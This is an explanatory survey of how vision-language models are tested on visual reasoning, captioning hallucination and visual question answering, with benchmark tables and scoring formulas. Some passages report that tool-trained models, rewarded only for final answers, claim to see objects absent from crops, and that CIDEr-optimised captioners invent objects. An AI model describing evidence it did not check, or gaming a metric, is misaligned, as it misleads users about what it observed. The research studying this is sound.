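Many current models have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much they write before answering. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026), a study of which visual abilities general models now have, measured how higher effort and tools each affected GPT-6 Astra's performance. More effort brought Astra up to the level of specialised models at spatial reasoning in flat images, drawing three-dimensional boxes around objects, and generating and editing images. It also helped Astra outline objects precisely, but the gains levelled off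 before Astra matched the specialised models.

Tools helped with charts, documents, counting and finding structures in medical images. To count objects, for example, the system first pointed to each one, as Molmo does. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor tools helped much on tasks where Astra was already strong. The gains were larger on tasks it could do only inconsistently.

Higher effort cost up to 13.22 times as much as the low-effort baseline, sometimes for a small improvement. Tool use cost only 1.04 to 1.20 times as much as its baseline, but that baseline already used very high effort. This explains why the increase was smaller than in VIALS, where tool use took at least 10 times as many tokens as a single call.

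Where gaps remained too large for either method, Rasheed and colleagues had the general model call a specialised one. For example, the general model can interpret the request, get distances from a depth-estimation model, and compare them.

### Questions about what a picture implies

Cropping can only reveal what is in the frame. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a test from Scale AI and Elorian, covers things that a scene implies but doesn't show, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones or why someone has stopped running after a bus. It has 522 tasks with 288 images and 234 silent videos. A model judge marks each free-text answer against criteria that people wrote, and scores are percentages.

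| | All tasks | Images | Videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.1 | 94.1 | 91.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.6 | 55.6 | 51.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.6 | 51.3 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41.6 | 47.2 | 34.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra, image or video removed | 6.6 | 2.4 | 11.7 |

The last row is a control that runs the same test without the images, and it shows that models cannot answer these questions from the words alone. The human score is partly a result of how the test was built, since reviewers rejected 85% of the proposed tasks, many because people might disagree about the answer. But the reviewers did not select questions that models get wrong, so the 40-point gap still needs an explanation.

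Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 failures by cause. They attributed 53% to errors in perception, such as misjudging an object's size or the direction it faces, 41% to errors in inferring what the picture does not show, and 5% to faulty logic. Better logic alone would have fixed few of these failures. The line between the first two groups is blurry because the most common single error, missing a decisive clue (21%), counts as an inference error, but a model may miss a clue because it did not perceive it.

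GPT-6 Astra's scores did not rise steadily with its effort setting. On questions about what had happened before the moment shown in the picture, it scored 48% at medium effort, 64% at high, 50% at the next level up and 56% at the maximum. On questions about what a person in the scene could reach, it scored between 22% and 26% at every setting.

On 388 of the tasks, the researchers also ran models with tools. Claude Opus 5's score rose from 30.8% to 51.3%, and the best result was 59.3%, from GPT-6 Astra in Codex. With tools, failures caused by missed clues fell from 154 to 110. But models still mistook objects that overlap in the picture for objects side by side in the scene. This error caused 102 failures without tools and 101 with them, because enlarging a flat picture does not restore its depth. In some runs, the model also abandoned a correct first reading.

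### Whether the reasoning checks the image

A higher score with tools does not show that a model used what the tools returned. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B to crop and enlarge images, rewarding only correct final answers, and tested the models throughout training, with and without the tool. Over 70% of the change in performance also appeared without the tool. Training on the same questions without the tool raised tool-free accuracy by about as much. Most of what the models learned was therefore general skill at answering such questions.

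The researchers then examined questions that Qwen2.5-VL still got wrong after training. In a sample of 100 where it had not used the tool, it should have used it in 82. In the 99 where it had, it cropped the wrong place in 52 and cropped the right place but still answered incorrectly in 37.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, tested whether models use the crops they request. When a model asked to enlarge part of a V\* photograph, they replaced the result with a crop that either contained the target object or did not, and recorded what the model wrote next. The figures are percentages, and lower is better.

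| Model | Claimed to see the object when it was absent | Claimed not to see it when it was present |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 98.8 | 1.6 |
| PixelReasoner | 56.9 | 2.3 |
| CodeV | 0.7 | 87.9 |
| FaithTwI | 2.2 | 8.7 |

DeepEyes almost always described the object as visible, whatever the crop showed, and CodeV usually described it as not visible. These two models and PixelReasoner used the tool on more than 94% of questions, yet it raised their accuracy by at most 3 points and sometimes lowered it. When Zhao and colleagues repeated DeepEyes' training, accuracy on V\* without tools rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, while the rate of describing an absent object as visible rose from 51.7% to 100%. Their explanation is that a model that can answer a question from the whole picture earns the reward whether or not it reads the crop, so nothing in the training corrects a false description.

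FaithTwI, their own model, trains on questions that pass a test:

accuracy with the correct crop − accuracy with the whole image alone ≥ δ

where δ is a minimum gain. The researchers measure both accuracies on the model as it currently stands, so questions drop out of the training set once it can answer them without zooming. FaithTwI reached 90.1% on V\*, compared with 78.5% for the Qwen2.5-VL model it started from. Its results support the explanation, although the training also included a reward for correct answers without tools and some unanswerable questions.

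All of these are small open models that can only crop, and they can often answer the questions from the full picture, so tool use can add little. Tools can be essential on VIALS, where much larger models could run code and take measurements, and where tools added up to 43 points.

#### A false sentence in the reasoning

The same doubt applies to written reasoning without tools. Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Checking*, put one sentence at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. The sentence was neutral, a promise to examine the image carefully, or a false statement about the image. Shown a photograph of a person in a black cap, the model answered "black" on its own, but "red" when its reasoning began with the claim that the cap was red.

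The researchers did this with 3,000 questions and ten open-weight models. Another version replaced the image with a written passage containing the true fact. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers, counting only questions that a model had answered correctly on its own.

| Type of question | Neutral sentence, with image | False sentence, with image | False sentence, with text instead |
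|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 94 | 50 | 86 |
| Charts | 96 | 69 | 79 |
| Mathematics on a page image | 94 | 78 | 87 |

On photographs, models corrected the false sentence only half the time, and they did no better on questions they had been almost certain about. They corrected it far more often when the evidence was text, so they seem to struggle mostly with checking words against a picture. Charts and mathematics may be easier because a false number contradicts other numbers on the page, while a red cap is as plausible as a black one. Correction rates ranged from 84% for Gemma 4 to 16% for ERNIE 4.5.

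The researchers planted the error, so the results do not show how often models make such mistakes on their own, and they cover only open-weight models of up to 35 billion parameters. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) found a related drift without planting a false claim. It swapped the image partway through the reasoning and encoded the new one from scratch. The more of the earlier reasoning the model kept, the worse it did at noticing what the new image showed. The decline was largest in models trained to write long reasoning.

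Reduced attention to the image does not seem to explain why models accept the false sentence. Lyu and colleagues compared attention to the image in runs that accepted the sentence and runs that corrected it, and found no clear difference in 9 of 12 comparisons. Artificially increasing that attention changed the correction rate by less than 5 points either way.

Adding the sentence "Let me check this condition against the image" improved all ten models' results on photographs by 2 to 15 points. On charts and mathematics, it also made some stronger models less likely to accept planted statements that were true. With the sentence added, Qwen3.6-35B kept only 80% of its correct answers on charts when the planted statement was true.

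Training worked better. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned two models on examples of reasoning that checks a false sentence against the image and rejects it. As a control, they fine-tuned copies of the models on the same questions with true sentences. InternVL3.5-8B went from correcting 61% of false sentences to 88%, compared with 70% for its control. MiMo-VL-7B went from 70% to 85%, while its control fell to 59%. Both trained models did nearly as well when the false sentence began "Looking at the image", a wording that was absent from their training examples and had made the untrained models much less likely to correct the error.

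## Captioning and the details that models invent or leave out

A caption can mention things that are not in the image or leave out things that are. The oldest scoring methods detect neither error well because they compare a caption's wording with captions that people wrote. On newer tests that check facts, models released in 2026 mostly get the facts they state right but leave out between a quarter and a half of the details tested.

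### How CIDEr scores a caption

Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014) designed the *CIDEr* score to measure how close a caption comes to what most people would write. It rewards the most typical description, which they observed is often not the one people like best.

CIDEr splits the model's caption and each human caption into n-grams, which are runs of one to four consecutive words. It gives each n-gram a weight:

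weight = (share of the caption's n-grams) × log(number of images / number of images whose human captions contain it)

A word that appears in the human captions for every image, such as "a", gets a weight of 0, and rare words get large weights. CIDEr then computes the cosine between the list of weights for the model's caption and the list for each human caption, and averages over the human captions. It does this separately for runs of one, two, three and four words and averages the four results.

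Suppose a collection has 1,000 images, and the human caption for one of them is "a dog with a frisbee". The words "a" and "with" appear in the captions of every image, "dog" and "ball" in those of 100 images each, and "frisbee" in those of 10. When only single words are compared, the caption "a dog with a ball" has a cosine similarity of 0.32 with the human one, while "a frisbee" has 0.89 because it contains the rarest word. Longer runs of words favour "a dog with a ball", which shares "a dog with a" with the human caption.

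The version in common use, CIDEr-D, also multiplies each comparison by a penalty for differences in length:

penalty = e^(−d² / (2 × 6²))

where d is the difference in words. Vedantam and colleagues added it because a model could otherwise raise its score by repeating words it was confident about. A caption 6 words longer than the human one keeps 61% of its score, and one 12 words longer keeps 14%. COCO's human captions average 11 words, so a 50-word description keeps less than a billionth of its score, however accurate it is.

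CIDEr worked well for the short captions of its time. In choosing which of two captions was closer to the human consensus on a set of photographs, it was right 82% of the time, compared with 90% for people. But it does not check whether an object is in the picture. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, show a photograph of a woman on the phone with no bench in it. The caption "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" scored 0.87, and a correct caption without the bench scored 0.54. (Most papers multiply these scores by 100.)

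Training a model to maximise CIDEr can encourage it to invent objects. Rohrbach and colleagues compared five models trained in the ordinary way with versions trained directly on CIDEr. The share of captions with an invented object rose in three of the five. For TopDown, one of the three, CIDEr improved from 107.6 to 117.2 while that share rose from 8.4% to 13.6%.

### Testing long descriptions

#### Asking people to choose

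For *CapArena*, Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025) collected 6,522 votes from graduate students, who compared two anonymous detailed descriptions of the same photograph and picked the better one. They were told to penalise invented objects heavily. The descriptions came from 14 models and the people who had written the DOCCI dataset. GPT-4o, then a leading model, ranked level with or above the human writers, who sometimes overlooked details that it included. Most open models ranked well below. Common mistakes included misdescribing unusual scenes and misreading the time on clocks.

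The votes also made it possible to test automatic scores. The first column of numbers shows how often a method made the same choice as a person, with ties as a third option. The second column shows how well the method's ranking of the models correlated with the human ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Method | Same choice as a person (%) | Correlation with the human ranking |
|---|---|---|
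| CIDEr | 38.4 | −0.28 |
| CLIPScore (CLIP's image-text similarity) | 32.5 | −0.57 |
| Choosing the longer description | 58.5 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 62.8 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o as judge, with a human description to consult | 62.7 | 0.94 |
| Another person | 68.3 | – |

CIDEr tended to rank the models in the wrong order, and choosing the longer description did much better. CLIPScore did worst, which fits CLIP's weakness on long captions. The GPT-4o judge was the best substitute for people, although GPT-4o was also one of the models being ranked. Its estimates of how often each model won differed from the human results by 4.4 points on average, compared with 8.2 for METEOR, an older word-matching score. You still can't tell from a vote which details in a description are wrong or missing.

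#### Asking questions of the caption

*CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a caption can replace its image. A model describes the image, and a text-only language model then answers multiple-choice questions from the description alone. The benchmark has 33,027 questions about 657 images, including photographs, documents, shopping pages and scenes for robots. The researchers first removed questions that a language model could answer better than chance without the image or a caption.

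The language model can also reply that the caption does not contain the answer, which earns 0.30 points on a question with four options, compared with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The scoring therefore favours a caption that leaves out a detail over one that gets it wrong.

Strong closed models scored 9.2 to 16.4 points lower when the answers came from their captions than when they answered from the image itself. Open models lost 11 to 32.4 points, and some lost more than 40 on the robot scenes. A model can therefore leave a detail out of its description even when it can answer a question about it.

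*CapProbe* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used the same approach with more questions per image, 74 on average, spread over the foreground and background. Thirteen models described each of 346 images in detail. The table shows five of the models. The third column counts only the questions that the language model tried to answer.

| Model | Questions it could answer from the caption (%) | Correct answers among those (%) | Average caption length (tokens) |
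|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 36.4 | 94.5 | 173 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 50.5 | 93.9 | 222 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | 58.3 | 93.4 | 349 |
| Qwen3.5-397B (February 2026) | 66.3 | 93.3 | 409 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 73.7 | 93.3 | 561 |

The models' captions differ far more in how much detail they include than in how accurate they are. Gemini's captions contained answers to twice as many questions as GPT-4o's and were only about one point less accurate. Captions were weakest on the number of objects, the camera's viewpoint and attributes such as colour and texture.

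Some of the difference comes from the length of each model's answer to the request "Please describe this image in detail." GPT-5.5 gave more correct answers per token than Gemini. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the factual notes that the questions are based on, so the test may favour the details that Gemini tends to mention.

The 7% of wrong answers doesn't measure how often captions invent details, because it includes the reader's own mistakes and the questions cover only things that are in the image. If a caption adds a cat to an empty sofa, there may be no question about the cat.

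#### Checking facts one by one

A third method starts from a list of facts. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *CAPEval*, had people write long descriptions of 300 images and split each description into single statements. A language model then marks each statement as correctly described in the model's caption, wrongly described or not mentioned. Two scores follow:

coverage = (correct + wrong) / all statements

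precision = correct / (correct + wrong)

If a list has 100 statements and a caption gets 50 right and 10 wrong, coverage is 60% and precision is 83%. Among ten open models, coverage ranged from 41.2% to 68.5% and precision from 45.1% to 86.1%. Qwen3-VL-32B scored highest on both. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B had 41.2% coverage and 50.4% precision, so about half of what it stated about the listed facts was wrong. Precision covers only the statements on the list, so an object that the model made up entirely does not lower it.

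### CHAIR and POPE

Rohrbach and colleagues designed a score called CHAIR to detect invented objects in captions. It uses a list of synonyms to match words in a caption, such as "player", to COCO's 80 object categories. An object counts as invented if it appears in neither the image's object labels nor its human-written captions.

CHAIR per object = invented objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIR per caption = captions with an invented object / all captions

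If a caption mentions five objects and one of them is not in the image, its hallucination rate per object is 20%. In 2018, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions from the models tested contained an invented object.

The first vision-language models built on large language models did worse. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) asked several of them for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description" of the same COCO photographs.

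| Model (2023) | Request | Average length | Per object (%) | Per caption (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | Short caption | 64.3 | 10.5 | 32.7 |
| LLaVA | Brief description | 90.7 | 18.8 | 62.7 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Short caption | 24.7 | 6.7 | 9.5 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Brief description | 116.2 | 9.2 | 31.5 |
| InstructBLIP | Short caption | 8.5 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| InstructBLIP | Brief description | 7.5 | 2.5 | 3.4 |

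Switching between two requests with nearly the same meaning almost doubled LLaVA's score per object. The score per caption also rises with length, since a longer caption has more chances to contain an error. InstructBLIP, which had low scores, wrote captions of about eight words.

A model can therefore lower its CHAIR score by mentioning fewer objects. Researchers now often report a second number beside it. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) adds recall, the share of the labelled objects that a caption mentions. The AMBER test does the same with 1,004 images and 337 kinds of object, according to *Tell Models Where to Deviate* (2026).

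Counting mentions also produces false alarms. *Not Every Mention Is a Claim* (2026) lists phrases that name an object without placing it in the scene, such as "waiting for the train", "a picture of a cat" and "no people are visible".

#### Yes-or-no questions

Li and colleagues proposed a test called POPE to avoid both the parsing and the effect of length. It asks questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", half about objects that are present and half about objects that are absent. The absent objects are chosen at random, from the most common objects in the dataset, or from the objects that most often appear alongside those in the picture, which is called the adversarial setting. Random guessing scores 50%.

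| Model (2023), accuracy in % | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 54.4 | 52.4 | 50.8 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 77.8 | 68.3 | 66.6 |
| InstructBLIP | 88.7 | 81.4 | 74.4 |

POPE asks models whether particular objects are in an image, and their answers matched what they wrote in captions. Of 1,445 objects that MiniGPT-4 said were absent, only 5 appeared in its captions. The evidence that POPE is stable across wordings is weaker. Li and colleagues tested this on LLaVA, which answered yes to at least 95% of the questions. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed between 66.7 and 68.7 under four wordings, but a model that always answers yes gets 66.7 whatever the wording.

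*RePOPE* (2025) rechecked the images in POPE and found that 9.3% of the "yes" labels were wrong and 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of the "no" labels. A model that answered every question correctly would lose about 5.5 points because of the wrong labels alone.

*SpecLook* (2026) shows how much label errors matter for recent systems. Its method accepts some answers after a single view of the image and sends harder questions on for closer inspection. On POPE, 234 of the accepted answers counted as wrong. With corrected labels, 137 of these were right, 41 concerned ambiguous questions, and 56 were errors. The accepted answers, which exclude the harder questions, were then 98.0% correct. POPE now does little to distinguish good models from one another.

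Researchers still often study invented objects because these have the clearest right answers, according to *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026). Other tests cover more kinds of error. In SHROOM-Visions, a 2026 competition, systems mark the exact words of a response that the image does not support. The labels separate invention from wrong descriptions of visible things, misread text and miscounting, according to *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026), a paper on one of the entries.

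### Why models invent objects

#### Objects that usually appear together

Li and colleagues found that about half of the objects invented by four models were among the ten most common in COCO. In photographs with a dining table, more than half of the invented objects were among the ten that most often appear with one. These shares are hard to interpret on their own, because models also mention common objects more often when those objects are present.

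POPE gives better evidence, since its questions about present objects are the same in all three settings. InstructBLIP's published scores imply that the model wrongly answered yes for 16% of the random absent objects, 31% of the common ones and 45% of those that usually accompany what is in the picture.

Rohrbach and colleagues had found the same pattern in older systems. One model described "a plate of food with broccoli and a fork" when there was no fork. Another model, which predicted words from the preceding text alone, ranked "fork" first, while a third that used only the image did not predict it. When they tested models on pictures with pairs of objects that had never appeared together in training, the share of TopDown's captions with an invented object rose from 8.4% to 11.3%.

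The text a model has already written can have the same effect. *VisER* (2026) found that an object missing from the image can get strong support from the scene, from objects that usually appear with it, or from the earlier part of the caption. This makes invented objects hard to detect from the model's internal signals.

#### Attention to the image over a long text

Attention weights add up to 1, so each word a model writes competes with the visual tokens for attention. Encoding the image only once, which Zhou and colleagues link to forgetting, should therefore matter more as the text gets longer. *Painting with Words* (2025) reports that models do hallucinate more in longer responses.

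The scores for the two requests only partly fit this. LLaVA's text grew by 41%, and its rate of invented objects per object mentioned rose from 10.5% to 18.8%. MiniGPT-4's text grew almost fivefold, but its rate rose only from 6.7% to 9.2%. A longer description also has to move from the obvious objects to small or half-hidden ones, which would raise the error rate even if attention to the image stayed constant. More direct evidence is also weak, because increasing attention to the image barely changed how often models corrected the false sentences that Lyu and colleagues planted.

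#### Errors in training captions

Li and colleagues suspected that machine-written instructions, such as LLaVA's, taught models to invent details. InstructBLIP, which had learned mostly from short answers in public datasets, invented the least. But it also wrote much shorter captions, so we can't tell from this comparison whether its training data or its caption length explains the difference.

In the CAPEval study, Liu and colleagues had ten captioning models describe the same 1.2 million images, then trained otherwise identical vision-language models on each set of captions. They compared the precision of the captions with the trained models' average score on three hallucination tests, including HallusionBench. Models trained on more precise captions tended to score better, but the relationship was not statistically significant (p = 0.124). Coverage had almost no relationship to hallucination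 (p = 0.914).

With only ten sets of captions, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. All the models also trained on the same 665,000 instruction samples, which may have diluted the effect of the captions. The result is compatible with the LLaVA-1.5 experiments, in which higher image resolution reduced hallucination.

### What the remedies gain and cost

#### Preference training

Preference training takes pairs of responses to the same request and makes the better one in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. *Beyond Seeing* (2026) creates such pairs by correcting captions. An annotating model receives a description and a list of labelled regions from Visual Genome. It marks each false claim about an object, attribute or relationship, explains the error, rates its severity and rewrites the description.

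With this method, if the list of labeled regions omits a true detail, the annotator may mark that detail as false, and training then discourages the model from mentioning it.

LLaVA-RLHF's 60% gain on a hallucination test came from training on human preferences. If longer responses contain more errors, though, preferring responses without errors may teach the model to be brief. *Painting with Words* therefore also counts the separate pieces of information in each response and rewards higher counts.

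A lower CIDEr score doesn't always mean worse captions. In 2018, Rohrbach and colleagues examined a model trained to write captions that a second network could not distinguish from human ones. With this training, the share of captions with an invented object fell from 10.7% to 8.2%. CIDEr also fell, from 100.4 to 79.3, but people judged the captions to be of comparable quality.

#### Contrasting answers with and without the image

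Another remedy changes how the model picks words and needs no training. For each word, the program runs the model once with the image and once without it, or with a distorted copy, and adjusts the score:

adjusted score = score with image + α × (score with image − score without image)

Suppose an image shows a plate of broccoli and carrots. The model gives "fork" a score of 2.0 with the image and 2.2 without it, and gives "carrot" 1.8 with the image and 0.5 without it. Before adjustment, "fork" has the higher score with the image. If α is 1, the adjusted scores are 1.8 for "fork" and 3.1 for "carrot", so the model writes "carrot". Lin and colleagues' correction for likely captions uses the same idea.

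*Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention* (2024) compared a method of this kind, VCD, with its own, which rearranges the visual tokens and changes how they attend to one another. The new method raised POPE accuracy by 5.5 to 7.9 points on three sets of images and beat VCD by 1.0 to 4.5 points. If both started from the same baseline, VCD gained roughly 3 to 4.5 points. The new method requires training, while VCD works on an already trained model but needs about twice the computation for each word.

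POPE's answers are one word long, so these gains do not show how full descriptions change. A method that reduces the scores of doubtful objects can lower CHAIR simply by removing content. *From Suppression to Repair* (2026) tries to avoid this, and reports the lowest CHAIR scores in its comparison and higher BLEU-1 scores on COCO captions. BLEU-1 mainly measures how many of a caption's words also occur in the human captions, so it is a weak check for omissions.

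#### Using an object detector

Neural Baby Talk builds its captions around objects found and labeled by a separate network, called an object detector. It invented objects least often of the captioning models in the 2018 comparison. An invented object appeared in 7.4% of its captions, compared with 8.3% for the model with the highest CIDEr score among those trained the same way. Its own CIDEr score was lower, at 105.1 against 113.7.

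The gain is small, and the test favoured this model because its detector had learned exactly the 80 categories that CHAIR counts. On pictures with new combinations of objects, its rate was 6.2%, compared with 11.3% for TopDown, but its detector had been trained on some of those test images.

Detectors also disagree with people about what is in a picture. Li and colleagues built a second version of POPE with labels from SEEM, an automatic segmentation tool, instead of human annotators, and InstructBLIP's accuracy in the adversarial setting fell from 74.4% to 62.5%. They attribute the drop to SEEM dividing images more finely, which makes the questions harder. A program that deleted every object missing from a detector's list would also depend on how that detector divides and names things, and it could not check colours, actions or text.

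## Visual question answering and answers that do not need the image

A model can often answer a question about an image from the wording of the question and what it learned in training, without using the image. Researchers call the model's expectation of an answer from the words alone a language prior. They measure its effect by running the same test with the images removed, which is called a no-image control.

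### How VQA accuracy works

Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, introduced the first large dataset of free-form questions about photographs. Ten people answered each question, and a model's answer scores

accuracy = min(number of people who gave that answer / 3, 1)

so an answer that at least three of the ten people gave counts in full. Before comparing answers, the scoring program changes them to lower case, writes numbers as digits and removes punctuation and articles.

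Suppose ten people answer a question about the colour of a backpack in the car park photograph. Six write "black", three write "dark grey" and one writes "navy". "Black" and "dark grey" both score 100%, "navy" scores 33% and "blue" scores 0. Published model scores use a slightly stricter version, which leaves out each person in turn and averages the ten results. "Dark grey" then scores 90%, because three of the ten comparisons include only two people who wrote it.

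The scoring program needs an exact match, so "joyful" scores zero if all the human answers are "happy". The formula also gives both yes and no a score of 100% if six people answer yes and four answer no. According to *Visual Question Answering* (2016), a survey of the field, a program that always answers yes scores 71% on the dataset's yes-or-no questions, although "yes" is the majority answer to only 58% of them.

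### Answering the first dataset from the question

The dataset has 614,163 questions about 204,721 COCO photographs. Agrawal and colleagues told the question writers to stump an imaginary "smart robot" and to ask only questions that require the image. They then trained a recurrent network on the questions and answers alone, and a second version that also received the image. The table compares both networks' scores with people's, in per cent. The human and network scores come from different portions of the test set.

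| | All questions | Yes or no | Numbers | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, question only | 40.8 | 67.6 | 25.8 | 21.2 |
| Network, question only | 50.4 | 78.4 | 34.7 | 30.0 |
| Network, question and image | 57.8 | 80.5 | 36.8 | 43.1 |
| People, question and image | 83.3 | 95.8 | 83.4 | 72.7 |

The image added only 7.4 points to the network's score. When neither had the image, the network beat people by nearly 10 points, because it had learned from the training questions which answers are common in this dataset.

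Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) give examples of these patterns in *Making the V in VQA Matter*. "Tennis" is the right answer to 41% of the questions that begin "What sport is", and "2" is right for 39% of those that begin "How many". The people who wrote the questions could see the photograph, so they asked whether it showed a clock tower only when it did. As a result, answering yes to every question that begins "Do you see a" scores 87%.

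### Two images for every question

Goyal and colleagues addressed this by balancing the answers to each question, because making "yes" and "no" equally common only across the whole dataset would still have let a model learn that particular opening words usually go with a particular answer. They showed each worker a question, its answer and the 24 photographs most similar to the original. The worker had to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer, and ten other people then answered the question for the new photograph. The resulting dataset, VQA v2, is the version used to evaluate Flamingo and BLIP-2.

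Workers found no suitable photograph for 22% of the questions, sometimes because the object was too small for the similar photographs to include it, or because the usual answer was almost always right, as with the colour of a banana. For about 9% of the questions, the most common answer for the new photograph was the same as for the original.

A question-only network trained on the original dataset scored 48.2% on the original questions and 41.4% on the balanced ones. The best system of the time fell from 60.4% to 54.2%, so it had also relied on the patterns. When Goyal and colleagues trained and tested on balanced data, adding the image to the question-only network raised its score by 8.6 points, compared with 6.2 points on the original data.

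The question-only network still scored 43.0% after training on the balanced data. A model that never receives the images gives the same answer for both photographs in a pair, and that answer can be right for one of them. To expose such a model, a test has to award a point only when both answers are right.

### The same problem in newer tests

The problem returned in benchmarks for models built on large language models, and these models know far more about the world than the 2015 network did. *NaturalBench* (2024) collects examples of it from tests that were then in common use. One question asks whether the African elephant is the smallest or the largest land animal. In MME, the test on which LLaVA-1.5 made large gains, the answer to whether an artwork exists in the form of a painting is yes 97.5% of the time, and the answer to whether it exists in the form of furniture is always no.

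Removing the questions that a language model can answer alone does not ensure that the rest require the image. MMStar, a test filtered in this way, still has "yes" as the right answer three times as often as "no" in its yes-or-no questions. NaturalBench split each of six popular tests in half and fine-tuned GPT-3.5, a text-only model, on the questions and answers of one half. On the other half, GPT-3.5 scored far above chance, and on some tests it matched a LLaVA-1.5 model that had trained with the images.

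#### The MMGist audit

Yuan, Ruan and colleagues audited 18 widely used benchmarks in *MMGist* (June 2026). They gave five models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the text of all 23,250 questions without the images, and collected eight answers to every question from each model. The models averaged 66.7% on AI2D, the test about school science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, the university-level exam.

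That is far above the 33.8% GPT-4 scored without images in 2023 and close to the 55.7% GPT-4V scored with them, though the figures may cover different parts of the exam. The rise could come from better knowledge and reasoning or from training on MMMU's published questions, and the audit does not separate these explanations.

Yuan and colleagues then filtered the questions in three steps:

- They removed 9,465 questions (40.7%) that the text-only models answered too often. The limit was 80% accuracy for yes-or-no questions and 50% for the rest.
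- They removed 4,954 of the remaining questions because 12 models, which this time received the images, averaged over 90% on them.
- They removed 1,569 questions with wrong reference answers, ambiguous wording or unreliable scoring, after other models had flagged them and people had checked them.

This left 7,262 questions, or 31.2%. The filter kept only 15.7% of MMMU's questions, compared with 96.0% for ZeroBench, a set of difficult visual puzzles. The best of 27 models on the filtered set, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 66.8% across seven abilities.

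The filtering barely changed the order of the models. The rank correlation between their scores on the full and filtered sets was 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. A contaminated test can therefore still show which of two models is better if the gap between them is reasonably large, but it is much less useful for judging how well either model reads images.

### Two tests that are harder to guess

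#### MMMU-Pro

*MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) is a version of MMMU rebuilt to be harder to answer from the text alone. One question in the original MMMU has a diagram of a virus infecting a bacterium, and the task is to label the five stages. Llama 3, a text-only model, replied that it could not see the image, then chose the right option because only that option listed the stages in their standard order.

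The researchers gave the questions to four text-only models, ten times each, and discarded any question that at least three of the models usually got right. They sampled 1,800 of the remaining questions and raised the number of options from four to ten. People checked the new options and dropped 70 questions, mostly because they were only weakly related to the image. The researchers also made a second version of the test in which the question appears inside a screenshot or photograph, and the model receives no separate text.

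| Model (2024) | Four options | Ten options | Ten options, question inside the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7 | 54.0 | 49.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.7 | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 59.3 | 49.2 | 43.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 52.3 | 38.0 | 24.0 |
| Random guessing | 24.9 | 12.8 | 12.4 |

Part of the drop from four options to ten is the loss of lucky guesses. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, its score is

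score = k + (1 − k) × g

where g is the score for random guessing. GPT-4o's 64.7% with four options gives a k of 0.53, which predicts 59.0% with ten. The actual score was 54.0%, so luck explains only about half of the drop. Yue and colleagues observed that models often pick the option closest to their reasoning without reaching a definite answer, and more options mean more wrong answers that lie close.

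Moving the question into the image sharply lowered some models' scores, and poor reading doesn't explain the drop. LLaVA-OneVision-72B copied out the text with 87.8% accuracy but scored 24.0% on the questions. Asking models to extract the text before answering made little difference for most of them.

Yue and colleagues warned that subtle shortcuts might remain. They also filtered with models from 2024, and stronger language models can exploit cues that those models missed.

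#### NaturalBench

*NaturalBench* also pairs images, as VQA v2 did, but scores each pair as a unit. Its makers searched two collections of captioned photographs for pairs that models such as CLIP matched to the wrong captions, since such photographs tend to look alike. ChatGPT then used the captions to write two questions for each pair, one with the answer yes for image A and no for image B, and the other the reverse. Two people checked every combination of image and question, and the makers kept only those on which both agreed.

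A model earns a point for group accuracy only when all four answers are right, so random guessing scores 1/16, or about 6%. Without the images, GPT-3.5 did no better than chance, even after fine-tuning on half of the test.

| | Single answers correct (%) | All four correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5 | 92.1 |
| OpenAI o3 (2025) | 86.1 | 55.1 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 81.6 | 39.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion parameters (2023) | 68.9 | 14.8 |
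| Random guessing | 50.0 | 6.3 |

A low group score can come from bias, but also from the strict scoring rule, which requires all four answers in a group to be correct. If a model's errors were independent, its group accuracy would be its single-answer accuracy to the fourth power. For o3 that is 55%, almost exactly its actual score. For LLaVA-1.5 it is 23%, well above its actual 14.8%. LLaVA-1.5's errors were not independent because it tended to give the same answer for both images.

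NaturalBench shows how much this tendency lowers accuracy by changing how a model turns probabilities into an answer. Normally the model answers yes if yes is more probable than no. If it gives yes a probability of 0.9 for the image where yes is right and 0.7 for the other, it answers yes both times. With a threshold of 0.8, both answers would be right. Setting the threshold separately for each group of four, so that the answers had to differ, raised GPT-4o's group accuracy from 40.5% to 75.6%.

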